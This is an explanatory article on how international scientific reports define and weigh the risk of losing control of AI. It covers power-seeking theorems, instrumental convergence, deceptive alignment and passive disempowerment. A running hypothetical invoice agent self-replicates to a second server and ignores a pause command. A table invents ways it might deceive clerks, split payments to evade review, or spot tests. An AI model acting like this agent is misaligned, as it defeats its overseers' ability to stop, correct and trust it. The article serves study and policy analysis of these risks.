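# Loss of control in scientific consensus documents on AI: definitions and evidence

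## What the documents are and what they mean by control

Loss of control is the risk that AI systems come to operate outside human control. The events it covers can range from a program running for an hour after its owner tried to switch it off to machines pushing humanity aside or wiping it out. Experts disagree about whether anything as extreme as the latter can happen. Governments put the subject on their joint agenda in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the declaration that followed listed problems of control among the risks of the most advanced systems. Since then, loss of control has had its own heading in international scientific reports, research agendas and legal texts, which do not all define it the same way.

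The documents deal with general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as chatbots that write text and computer code, rather than software built for one job like playing chess. Much of the recent worry concerns AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment account. An agent's mistake may take effect before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody uses the output.

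### Assessments, agendas and codes

A consensus document sets out where a group of experts, convened or mandated to write it, agree and disagree. Some of these documents assess evidence, and some set research priorities. Codes, which give companies duties, are consensus documents only in a loose sense.

The best-known assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and reached its second edition in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A team of more than 30 people wrote it, led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the EU and the UN, nominated members to an advisory panel; the United States does not appear in the published list. The panel comments on drafts, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including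 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers decide what to do with the comments. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

The report's statements have passed expert review, but according to its disclaimer, they do not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual writer or any of the thirty governments that supported it. Bengio and colleagues claim a high degree of convergence on core findings, for example that capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated. They note that contributors differ on how severe the risks may become.

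The United Nations has its own assessment panel of 40 scientists and experts from every region, who serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company (UN, 2026). The UN announced the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel's job is to supply evidence for policy. The same announcement includes an appeal for leaders to act "without delay", but this came from Secretary-General António Guterres and is not a finding of the panel.

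*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Casper, Mindermann and others (2026), is a research agenda written around a meeting that Singapore organised on 18 and 19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including academics, officials and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The draft went to a steering committee of fourteen and to all participants. After several rounds of written and in-person comments, the writers aimed to keep the points on which a varied group of researchers broadly agreed. Contributors spoke as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

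Casper and Mindermann state that the agenda is not a policy document and that research on AI policy is outside its scope. It still has a chapter for policymakers that sorts the research by policy area, and its summary calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt the best safety practices. Most of its recommendations, however, are for experiments and tools.

A code gets its force from the companies that sign it and the law behind it, more than from who wrote it. The main example is the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and they have agreed to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU AI Office. Bengio and colleagues classify the code as non-binding, which is fair in that no company has to sign, but they also expected full enforcement from mid-2026, so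 the code can still have consequences. Because a code is itself policy, or at least the instructions for carrying one out, it doesn't need to recommend policy.

Several people worked on more than one of these documents. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the lead writers on the Singapore agenda, also worked on the International AI Safety Report, and some of the agenda's material comes from that report. Agreement between two of the documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independently written documents would be.

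### Directing, correcting and stopping a system

Having control over a system means being able to direct, correct and stop it. It is possible to have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a firm may be able to shut down its old stock-keeping software but have nobody left who can change how it works.

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. Casper and Mindermann define it as the activity of monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, though they add that their definitions only fix how they themselves use the terms. A system that nobody monitors any more, but that its owner could still stop at any moment, is under control by the first definition but not by the second.

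The accounts department of a medium-sized firm might, for example, give an AI agent access to its mailbox, supplier list and bank account, and tell it to pay incoming invoices.

In March the agent misreads a scanned invoice and pays £9,100 instead of the £1,900 the supplier asked for. This is a malfunction, and people are able to correct it throughout. A clerk spots the error, pauses the agent, gets the money back and changes the instructions.

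In April an employee adds a fake supplier and tells the agent to pay it, which the agent does. This is misuse, since the agent is under control but the wrong person is controlling it. An outsider could get the same result by hiding an instruction in the text of an invoice, which is known as prompt injection.

In May the department sets a cap on daily payments. The agent, still working through its backlog, copies its login details to a second server and keeps making payments from there. The clerk presses pause, but the payments continue. The firm's technicians shut down one copy and find another. This is loss of control because nobody can direct, correct or stop the agent, and nobody intended this to happen.

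In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, either because their aims are faulty or because someone deliberately instructed them to. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, but they acknowledge that the second case would also be misuse.

Passive loss of control happens when people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer exercise control, even though no system resists them. For example, an AI agent might pay a firm's invoices correctly for six years while the clerks who knew the suppliers retire. The firm then discovers that no one there can check the agent's decisions or do the work without it, although there was no incident to report and no stop button failed.

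### Words for what systems do, and for what tests miss

Misalignment is a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. One source is training, where developers have to replace what they want with something a computer can score. For example, a model learns to predict the next word in a text, while its developers want accurate and helpful answers, and these aims only partly overlap. Developers, users and society may also want different things, so calling a system misaligned means little without specifying whose intentions it conflicts with.

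Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. Most accountants, for example, could steal from their employers but never do. The distinction matters for nearly every experiment on loss of control, because a test in which an agent copies itself to another computer does not show whether it would do so without being encouraged to.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test objective through a shortcut that doesn't serve the objective's purpose. If the firm had scored its agent on the number of invoices marked as settled, the agent could have marked them all as settled without paying any. A model that finds such shortcuts in a safety test can also mislead its examiners, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities or tendencies could then go unnoticed until the model is in use.

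Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. It is one form of situational awareness, the wider ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. Casper and Mindermann observe that evaluation awareness erodes trust in the validity of some assessments. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would otherwise.

### The evidence dilemma

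Unreliable tests are a problem for researchers and a worse one for governments, which face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts on weak evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprotected.

Evidence lags behind AI development for several reasons. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft and negotiate. Developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal test results private, sometimes for good commercial reasons. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave once people use it. The lag is worst for the risks that scientists understand least. There is now solid data on some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues note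 that the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

The UN announcement gives a shorter version, in which policymakers need scientific evidence but may have missed their chance to act once it is conclusive. This version mentions the downside of delay but not of acting too soon, so a reader could easily take it as a case for acting early. The fuller version is a dilemma because it favors neither acting early nor acting late.

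Loss of control is hard to fit into this scheme. When criminals use AI for fraud, policymakers can count the victims and respond, if slowly. The most convincing evidence of an irreversible loss of control would come too late to be useful. This is a reason to take indirect evidence seriously, but not to overstate its strength, which is a considerable temptation.

### Seventy years of speculation

The worry about losing control of AI is much older than any data on it. Alan Turing (1951), one of the founders of computer science, expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. He said so in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme.

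Nine years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described how it might happen in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He thought that machines that learn may develop unforeseen strategies faster than their programmers can follow. His example was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may produce a policy that wins on points but leads to the country's destruction. This problem is now called reward hacking. Wiener also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water while his master is away. The broom keeps obeying the order, the apprentice cannot make it stop, and he has nearly drowned by the time the master returns.

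The statistician I. J. Good followed in 1966 with "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", an essay on machines cleverer than any person.

The label stuck for decent reasons. None of the three had a machine that could do what they described, and nobody could test their reasoning or the later argument that a system with a goal would tend to resist correction. Sceptics have since made more specific objections. Some hold that AI systems will never acquire the capabilities a loss of control would require, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Each improvement in agents weakens the first objection somewhat. The second depends on how well monitoring works, and evaluation awareness makes monitoring less reliable.

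Better AI systems have revived the old concern about loss of control but have not settled it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, still described the scenarios as hypothesised and judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to bring them about. But they treated loss of control as a risk whose likelihood is uncertain and whose severity could be extreme.

How much a new piece of evidence changes that judgement depends on the definition of loss of control, and definitions differ in three ways. The first is whether a system has to work against its operators, or whether the firm that forgot how to pay its own bills has also lost control. The second is how bad the result must be and how long it must last. The technicians in the office, for example, might have found every copy of the agent within twenty minutes, or never. The third is the kind of evidence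 offered. An argument from principle, a laboratory experiment and an incident on real servers can all be presented as evidence about loss of control, but they do not carry equal weight.

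## The first International AI Safety Reports, 2024 and 2025

### The mandate from Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It names intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as possible sources of substantial risk from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It attributes these issues partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what such models can do. The declaration does not use the phrase "loss of control".

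The wording is vague, but it excludes some cases. It covers only "unintended" issues, so a person who deliberately lets a system run out of control belongs under misuse. A firm that relies on AI to pay its bills and forgets how to do it is also excluded, because that isn't an alignment issue.

*Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK government's account of the meeting, uses the plainer phrase "loss of control". The roughly 150 participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. They did not agree on which risks should come first, and some suggested that AI's wider effects on society could also be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. One proposal was that any AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. The summary carries less weight than the declaration because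 one government wrote it and the others did not have to agree to its wording.

The declaration also committed the countries to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks. On 2 November 2023 they agreed to support a "State of the Science" report, which the UK's science ministry asked Bengio to chair. That report became the International AI Safety Report.

### The two definitions

Bengio's team had six months to write the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which came out in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) followed in January 2025 with 96. The United States had a member on the advisory panels for both reports, but not in 2026. The team kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others reviewed the full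 report.

The interim report defines loss of control as a possible future in which "society can no longer meaningfully constrain" certain advanced AI agents, even when it is clear that they are causing harm. The January 2025 report defines it as a hypothetical future in which one or more general-purpose systems run "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

The most important change is from "society" to "anyone". Suppose a criminal gang runs an AI agent that the police and the hosting companies cannot shut down, but the gang can stop it at any time. This could count as loss of control under the 2024 wording, because society cannot constrain the agent, but not under the 2025 wording, because the gang still controls it.

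The 2025 definition also adds the condition that there is no clear path to regaining control. An agent that escapes control for an afternoon does not qualify if technicians know how to track it down. The invoice agent that copied itself to a second server would count only if the technicians had no good idea how to find the remaining copies. The report doesn't specify how clear the path has to be, or whether it is enough that someone could find it.

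The 2025 definition no longer mentions harm. The 2024 definition concerns whether people could restrain the agents if they saw them doing damage, whereas the 2025 definition would cover a single harmless program on a forgotten server if nobody could access it. The later definition is therefore stricter about whether control can be recovered but looser about consequences. Both editions acknowledge that losing control need not be catastrophic, noting that computer viruses have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

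The change from "agents" to "systems" matters less than it seems, because the interim report's executive summary already uses "systems" and both chapters are mostly about agents.

### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 report distinguishes "active" from "passive" loss of control but warns that the field has no standard vocabulary. Most research on active loss of control has focused on unintended cases.

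In cases of intentional loss of control, a person with a sufficiently capable system tells it to resist interference and ignore any later request to stop. The person might want to cause harm or protect the system from outsiders, or might believe that humanity ought to make way for superior machines. The report cites a founding figure of modern machine learning who has argued that "we should not resist succession". It found limited evidence on how many people would want to do this and little work on preventing it. At the Bletchley summit, such cases would have come under misuse.

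Passive loss of control can happen in two ways. People may delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast or too opaque for anyone to check. Or people may be able to check the decisions but not do so, because they trust the system and no rule requires it. Research on automation bias supports the second possibility, having recorded many cases of people complacently following a machine's recommendations. Competition makes both more likely, because a company or government that checks every decision may fall behind one that doesn't.

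Passive loss of control fits the 2025 definition badly. The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines control as an ability, much as its 2026 successor does. A hospital whose doctors approve every software recommendation without reading it can still step in, but has stopped doing so. It loses that ability later, when the doctors can no longer judge the recommendations or the wards cannot run without the software, and the report doesn't say how anyone would recognise that point. The heading of malfunctions doesn't suit the passive case either, since every system may be working as designed.

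The 2024 interim report has no separate category for passive loss of control, but it gives social causes more prominence than the 2025 report does. It attributes loss of control to a combination of technical limits and pressure to delegate, and it mentions automated decisions in government, the military and the courts. The 2025 report covers passive loss of control in one paragraph before turning to the active kind, and acknowledges that the passive kind has received particularly little study.

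### Gradual disempowerment

A fuller account of the passive threat appeared in the same month, too late for the January report, whose text was finished on 5 December 2024. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even incremental AI development could end in an existential catastrophe, as people slowly lose influence over the main systems on which societies run. They think current trends and incentives could be enough, without a single transformative advance in AI or a hostile machine.

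A state funded by taxes on wages needs people who are healthy, educated and more or less willing to work, so it has some reason to listen to them. If machines do most of the work and the state taxes the machines' owners, it has less reason to listen, even though no law has changed and everybody can still vote. A similar shift could happen in companies that no longer need staff.

In this scenario, every AI system might obey its owner perfectly. Each system would then be under somebody's control, so the scenario would not meet the 2025 definition, even if most people had little say left. The 2024 definition comes closer to covering it because it refers to society. Whether gradual disempowerment is a kind of loss of control therefore depends on whether the term means losing control over AI systems or over the direction of society.

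*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) nevertheless includes a pathway for "gradual loss of control", in which capable AI comes into wide use, pushes people out of paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. No single agent or event causes the outcome, so fixing a model would do little. Much of the protection would have to come later, from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's material needs are met.

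The labour market chapters of the same international reports are less alarming about whether capable AI would lead to mass displacement. The interim report notes that economists regarded a dramatic fall in the demand for labour as a relatively fringe scenario. It adds that some demand for human work might survive even if machines could do nearly all knowledge work more cheaply, because customers might prefer people or because of concerns about ethics and control. According to figures cited in the 2025 report, 27% of American firms that used AI had replaced some worker tasks, but only 5% had seen any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases. However, labour's share of global income fell by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2022. All this evidence comes from earlier technology and is of little use for predicting the effects of AI agents that could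 do whole jobs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a more theoretical criticism of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has described an "accumulative" path to catastrophe through many smaller disruptions. It argues that both accounts assume technological progress continues without interruption while humans gradually lose power. There is reason to doubt this, because AI development depends on chip factories, power stations, investors and paying customers, and a society in serious trouble may not be able to keep supplying them.

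A defender could answer that a slump might delay the process without restoring the influence people had already lost. That seems right, but it weakens the claim that the scenario requires nothing unusual. AI progress would have to continue despite the damage it causes, and nobody has shown that it would.

### The instrumental convergence argument

For active loss of control there was more theory to draw on. The central idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell all developed versions of it between 2008 and 2019. The argument from there to loss of control goes roughly like this:

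1. A sufficiently capable AI system pursues a goal, in the sense that it chooses actions according to how well they serve some objective.
2. Some intermediate aims serve almost any objective. A system will usually get further if it stays switched on, has more resources and keeps its options open.
3. An overseer can correct the system or shut it down, and either could get in the way of the objective. So avoiding the overseer's control is also a useful intermediate aim.
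4. Training does not reliably give a system the objective its developers had in mind.
5. A system with the wrong objective, and with enough capability to get its way, will therefore tend to undermine human control.

Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without a built-in survival instinct, it has a reason to make itself hard to switch off, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

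The 2025 report describes two ways training can go wrong, which are relevant to the claim about training in the fourth step. One is goal misspecification, where the feedback rewards the wrong thing, as in the reward hacking described earlier. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where the feedback is right but the system learns the wrong lesson from it. For example, one game-playing program learned to go where a coin usually lay instead of picking up the coin. The report found little evidence that misgeneralisation was yet a major problem in general-purpose AI.

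On loss of control, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 is most concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a system at first appears to do what its overseers want. It gives the example of a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off it only when its owner is home. If AI systems can tell when they are being watched, training could in principle teach them to behave well only then. At the time, researchers had studied this mainly in artificial set-ups, and the report could not say how likely it would be in practice.

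### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the second step of the argument. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of decision-making in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time, with a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) making later rewards count for less.

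By power they mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state *s*, they define it as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *R* is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution 𝒟, and *V\** is the highest discounted reward an agent could collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* itself, averages over 𝒟 and rescales the result. A state has high power if an agent starting there could do well under many reward functions.

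A toy example shows where the theorem comes from. An agent can go left to an off-switch, which turns it off for good, or right to a room with three doors, each leading to a place where it can stay forever. The off state and the three places each have a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent cares almost entirely about the long run. All four are equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal in three cases out of four. The room has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three such random rewards, and the off state has a power of 1/2.

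The proof starts with any reward function under which being off is best, and swaps the reward for being off with the reward behind the first door, which makes the first door best. The same works for the other two doors, so each reward function that favours shutdown has three variants that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues call this kind of structure a symmetry and prove that optimal policies tend to seek power in environments with the right symmetries. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries, and most reward functions in such environments make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

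The theorem supports only limited conclusions about trained AI systems. It concerns optimal policies, and no trained system acts optimally. The result also depends on the structure of the environment, and "most" is a count of possible reward functions, whether or not a developer would use them. Turner and colleagues said they made no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible, and they left extending the theory to trained systems for later work.

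Power-seeking is also not optimal by definition. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample with two possible actions, again with random rewards between 0 and 1. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but the action that leads to less power is optimal with a probability of 2/3.

Later theorems relaxed some of the conditions. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the result holds for a broad class of decision-makers, including imperfect ones, that can be directed at different goals by changing a parameter. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended it in 2023 to agents that learn goals in training, given certain assumptions about which goals the training allows. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews this work, still calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained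 systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

### Objections and replies

The 2024 interim report raises the obvious objection that most of the mathematics assumes an AI system's goal is chosen at random, while developers have considerable influence over what a system learns. The 2025 report says more bluntly that some key models wrongly assume, for simplicity, that every way of generalising from the training data is equally likely.

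The reply is that the argument only concerns training that has gone wrong. Developers who knew exactly what goal they were instilling would have no problem, but if they miss, most of the goals they might instil instead favour avoiding control. This supports part of the argument, but not much follows about probabilities without knowing how training misses. In the toy example, a developer might reward the agent heavily for going to the off-switch whenever somebody asks. If training gets a few of the other rewards slightly wrong, being off is still best when somebody asks. The three-to-one count is informative only if errors scatter widely over the possible goals, and the theorems don't address whether they do in real training.

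Another objection is that even if power is often useful, a system might not seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, which neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish. For example, the coffee robot has a reason to stop someone from switching it off on the way to the café, but this doesn't give it a reason to seize the power grid, which would be slow and risky and would barely help it get coffee.

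Tarsney (2025) offers a partial answer in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He thinks the theorems make fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals, namely that it maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards, and substantial assumptions about the situations it faces. He therefore uses a more abstract framework, with three versions of instrumental convergence and several measures of power, and finds that power is to some degree a convergent aim on each measure. He concludes that the instrumental convergence claim has an element of truth but may not help much with prediction, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power.

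Thorstad is right that a general tendency to seek useful resources falls well short of a takeover, and Tarsney's answer is most helpful for systems far more powerful than any the 2024 and 2025 writers could examine. But this doesn't show that only weak systems exist or that strong ones can be ignored. If taking over became easy enough, the robot would no longer have a reason not to do it.

The third difficulty comes from Turner himself, who has argued that trained systems do not, in general, optimise the reward used to train them. Reward shapes a system's behaviour during training, but the finished system need not pursue reward. If so, a theorem about policies that maximise reward may not describe language models. The 2025 report makes the related point that researchers do not understand well what a "goal" is in a general-purpose model and cannot observe one directly.

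One reply to this doesn't depend on perfect reward maximisers. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), gaining power often leads to results that trainers reward, so training could reinforce power-seeking whatever goals the system ends up with. Punishing this behaviour when trainers notice it might then teach the system to seek power discreetly. The worry is reasonable, but it is a hypothesis about training that only experiments can settle.

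The theorems show that an agent can have good reason to avoid shutdown without fear, pride or a wish to dominate anyone. This answers the objection that the whole idea comes from imagining machines with human ambitions. The theorems don't establish how often trained systems are like that agent. In 2024 the interim report could cite one mathematical finding and some early experiments under more realistic conditions, and it described this support as weak.

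### Current systems and the likelihood of losing control

The two editions agree about the AI systems that existed when each was written. In the interim report of May 2024, the experts broadly agreed that known general-purpose AI posed no significant risk of loss of control, and the report calls the risk negligible. The 2025 report states that existing systems are not capable of undermining human control, but notes modest advances in relevant abilities. Tests of o1, then OpenAI's newest model, had found rudimentary versions of several of these abilities.

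The 2025 report lists ten abilities that could help an AI system undermine human control, including deception, persuasion, hacking, building better AI and making copies of itself. Experts did not know which combination, if any, would be enough. That would also depend on the system's tools and the safeguards around it, so better oversight could increase the level of ability needed. According to the report, systems were unlikely to acquire sufficient capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case the possibility could not be ruled out.

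Neither edition gives a probability for loss of control. Both report that some experts consider it implausible, others consider it likely, and a group in between sees it as a risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. In the 2024 edition this middle group considers the risk "low-likelihood", and in the January 2025 edition "modest-likelihood". The 2025 edition doesn't explain the change or cite a survey to support it, so it is hard to know whether expert opinion changed or only the wording did.

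The two reports also differ in how they describe a well-known statement, signed by several hundred AI researchers and developers, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The interim report notes that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control. The 2025 report describes loss of control as one of the concerns that led people to sign it. Both can be true, but the 2025 description makes the statement sound like more direct support for concern about loss of control than its text provides.

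The interim report warned that scientists' opinions cannot replace research and that there was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood of loss of control. Panel member Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland recorded his concern that the report's tone was excessively negative and could give policymakers the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever they did.

After the January report was written but before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than its predecessors at programming and at abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note saying that the results were relevant to loss of control, among other risks, and that readers should bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since his colleagues wrote their assessments. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded further improvement in control-undermining capabilities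 in tests, but still found too little evidence to say reliably whether these capabilities would lead to loss of control.

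## The International AI Safety Report of February 2026

Two shorter Key Updates to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in 2025. One covered new capabilities of general-purpose AI, and the other, published in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. No Key Update seems to have appeared since the second edition.

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The United States, whose government has the most direct power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is not on the published list. The list opens with the word "including", which could mean it is incomplete, but it names exactly 29 countries, the same number given on the report's page on Bengio's website. The gap is more political than scientific, since American academics still helped to write the report.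 There is no stated reason for the absence.

### Extremely costly or impossible to undo

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control scenarios as ones in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their executive summary keeps the 2025 wording, under which there is "no clear path to regaining control". They probably meant the same thing, but the two definitions can differ on whether a scenario counts as loss of control.

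Suppose the invoice agent copies itself to thousands of machines belonging to a large cloud provider. The provider knows how to remove it, but would have to switch off its data centres for two days, cutting off the hospitals and banks that depend on them. This is loss of control under the chapter's definition, because regaining control would be enormously costly, but not under the summary's, because the path to regaining it is clear. Or suppose the firm's technicians don't know where the last copy is, and it turns out to be on an old test server that anyone could have wiped in five minutes. Until they found it, they had no clear path to regaining control, so this was loss of control under the summary's definition but not under the chapter's.

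The chapter's version seems better, because the severity of the situation depends more on what it would take to end it than on whether anyone has worked out how. It leaves open what counts as "extremely costly", and for whom. A £2 million bill that a government could easily pay might bankrupt the firm.

This threshold excludes most of what goes wrong with AI today. Bengio and colleagues treat made-up facts, faulty code and bad medical advice as reliability problems, which have their own chapter. They add that loss of control would take systems with substantially greater capabilities, used in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight. But the definition doesn't require sophistication. A fairly stupid agent that spread the way computer viruses do could be extremely costly to remove, and it is unclear whether that would count as loss of control.

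The loss of control chapter still cites present misbehaviour as evidence. In one case, an early version of a leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Nobody had intended this, so the chatbot was misaligned, but its developer could still switch it off. According to the chapter, it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

The 2026 report covers passive loss of control in a footnote, whereas the 2025 report gave it a paragraph. The footnote limits the chapter to active loss of control and refers readers to the chapter on human autonomy, which partly covers similar scenarios. That chapter discusses individuals at length, including people whose critical thinking weakens when they rely on AI and people who grow lonelier while using companion apps. An institution's dependence on software, such as a hospital that can no longer run its wards without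 it, is a different kind of problem. The reduced coverage is a little surprising because Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, were both on the writing team.

The footnote matters when people quote the report's conclusion that current systems cannot cause loss of control, because that conclusion covers only active loss of control. Passive loss of control doesn't require a system that can deceive anyone or copy itself, so the reasons for the conclusion don't apply to it.

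### Capabilities, propensity and environment

According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control scenario would require three conditions. A system must have the capabilities to undermine human control. It must have a harmful propensity, meaning a tendency to use those capabilities in ways that lead to loss of control. And people must have deployed it in an environment that gives it the access and opportunity to do harm.

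All of these were present when the invoice agent ignored the pause button. If it had been unable to copy its login details, the clerk could have stopped it. If it had tended to accept the new cap on payments, it would have had no reason to move. If the department had let it prepare payments but not send them, the copies could have done little damage.

The chapter lists seven relevant capabilities. The examples in the table are invented.

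| Capability | What it means | What the invoice agent might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting alone, making and carrying out plans, delegating, using tools and reaching goals despite obstacles | Find another way to pay when the bank's website is down |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others | Report that payments have stopped when they haven't |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | Predict which entries the clerk will check |
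| Situational awareness | Using information about itself, the ways people can modify it and where it is running | Recognise a trial run with fake invoices |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round or disabling monitoring | Split a payment so that neither half triggers a review |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to do or believe something | Talk the clerk into raising the cap |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself | Set itself up on a second server |

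The 2025 report listed ten capabilities. The 2026 list is shorter and has no separate entries for hacking or building better AI. The chapter still discusses both elsewhere, because a system that can hack might stop people from regaining control, and automated AI research could bring all the other capabilities sooner. The 2026 list is explicitly incomplete, so a capability's absence from it doesn't mean that it is no longer a concern.

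The definitions in the International AI Safety Report refer only to a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious. A system can therefore be deceptive in this sense without wanting to deceive anybody. This avoids a long philosophical argument, but it blurs the line between capability and propensity, because the report defines deception and oversight evasion as behaviour, and so both entries cover what a system does as well as what it can do.

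A harmful propensity could come from a person or from training. The 2026 report mentions several human motives, including malice, the belief that machines should have more freedom, and affection, which was not in the earlier editions' account. As people become more attached to AI systems, some may try to remove the restrictions on them for ethical reasons. Nobody knows how common such motives are, or whether the people who have them could direct a future system to undermine control.

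The more common concern is unintended misalignment. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that developers use to train them. If this continues, harmful propensities will tend to increase with capability, and developers can't assume that stronger models will behave as well as weaker ones.

The chapter describes the deployment environment using three factors from work by Charlotte Stix, who was also on the writing team, and her colleagues. Criticality is the importance of whatever the system deals with, so an agent that helps run a power grid is in a more critical environment than one that orders stationery. Access covers the resources and channels through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or cloud computing. Permissions are the actions the system is authorised to take, such as running code or sending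 money.

Access and permission are easy to confuse. An agent that can open a firm's banking page but isn't authorised to make payments has access without permission. It might turn that access into permission, for example by persuading a clerk to approve a payment, which is one reason an agent's capabilities and its environment can't be assessed separately.

The environment is the condition people can change most easily. Checking whether training has given a model the right goals is an unsolved scientific problem, but a firm can immediately restrict its agent to drafting payments without sending them. This restriction costs money because the agent saves less work if a clerk has to approve each payment, and a rival may choose not to impose it. Bengio and colleagues expect such competitive pressures to influence where companies deploy AI and how much they spend on safeguards, particularly if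 companies believe that adopting AI early brings a lasting advantage.

### How two experts can be ninety times apart

Bengio and colleagues attribute disagreement about the risk of loss of control to differing expectations about AI's future capabilities, propensities and deployment. They don't quantify these differences, but hypothetical numbers show how modest differences on each can add up to a large disagreement about the overall risk.

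Suppose one expert thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will build a sufficiently capable system, a 50% chance that such a system would have a harmful propensity, and a 60% chance that people would then deploy it where it could escape control. Another expert puts the figures at 30%, 5% and 20%. Their overall estimates are

$$0.9\times0.5\times0.6=0.27\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.3\times0.05\times0.2=0.003$$

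or 27% and 0.3%. They differ by a factor of three on capabilities, ten on propensity and three on deployment, and multiplying these gives a factor of ninety. One of them might call loss of control among the most serious problems in the world while the other finds it hard to see what the fuss is about, although they have no single enormous disagreement.

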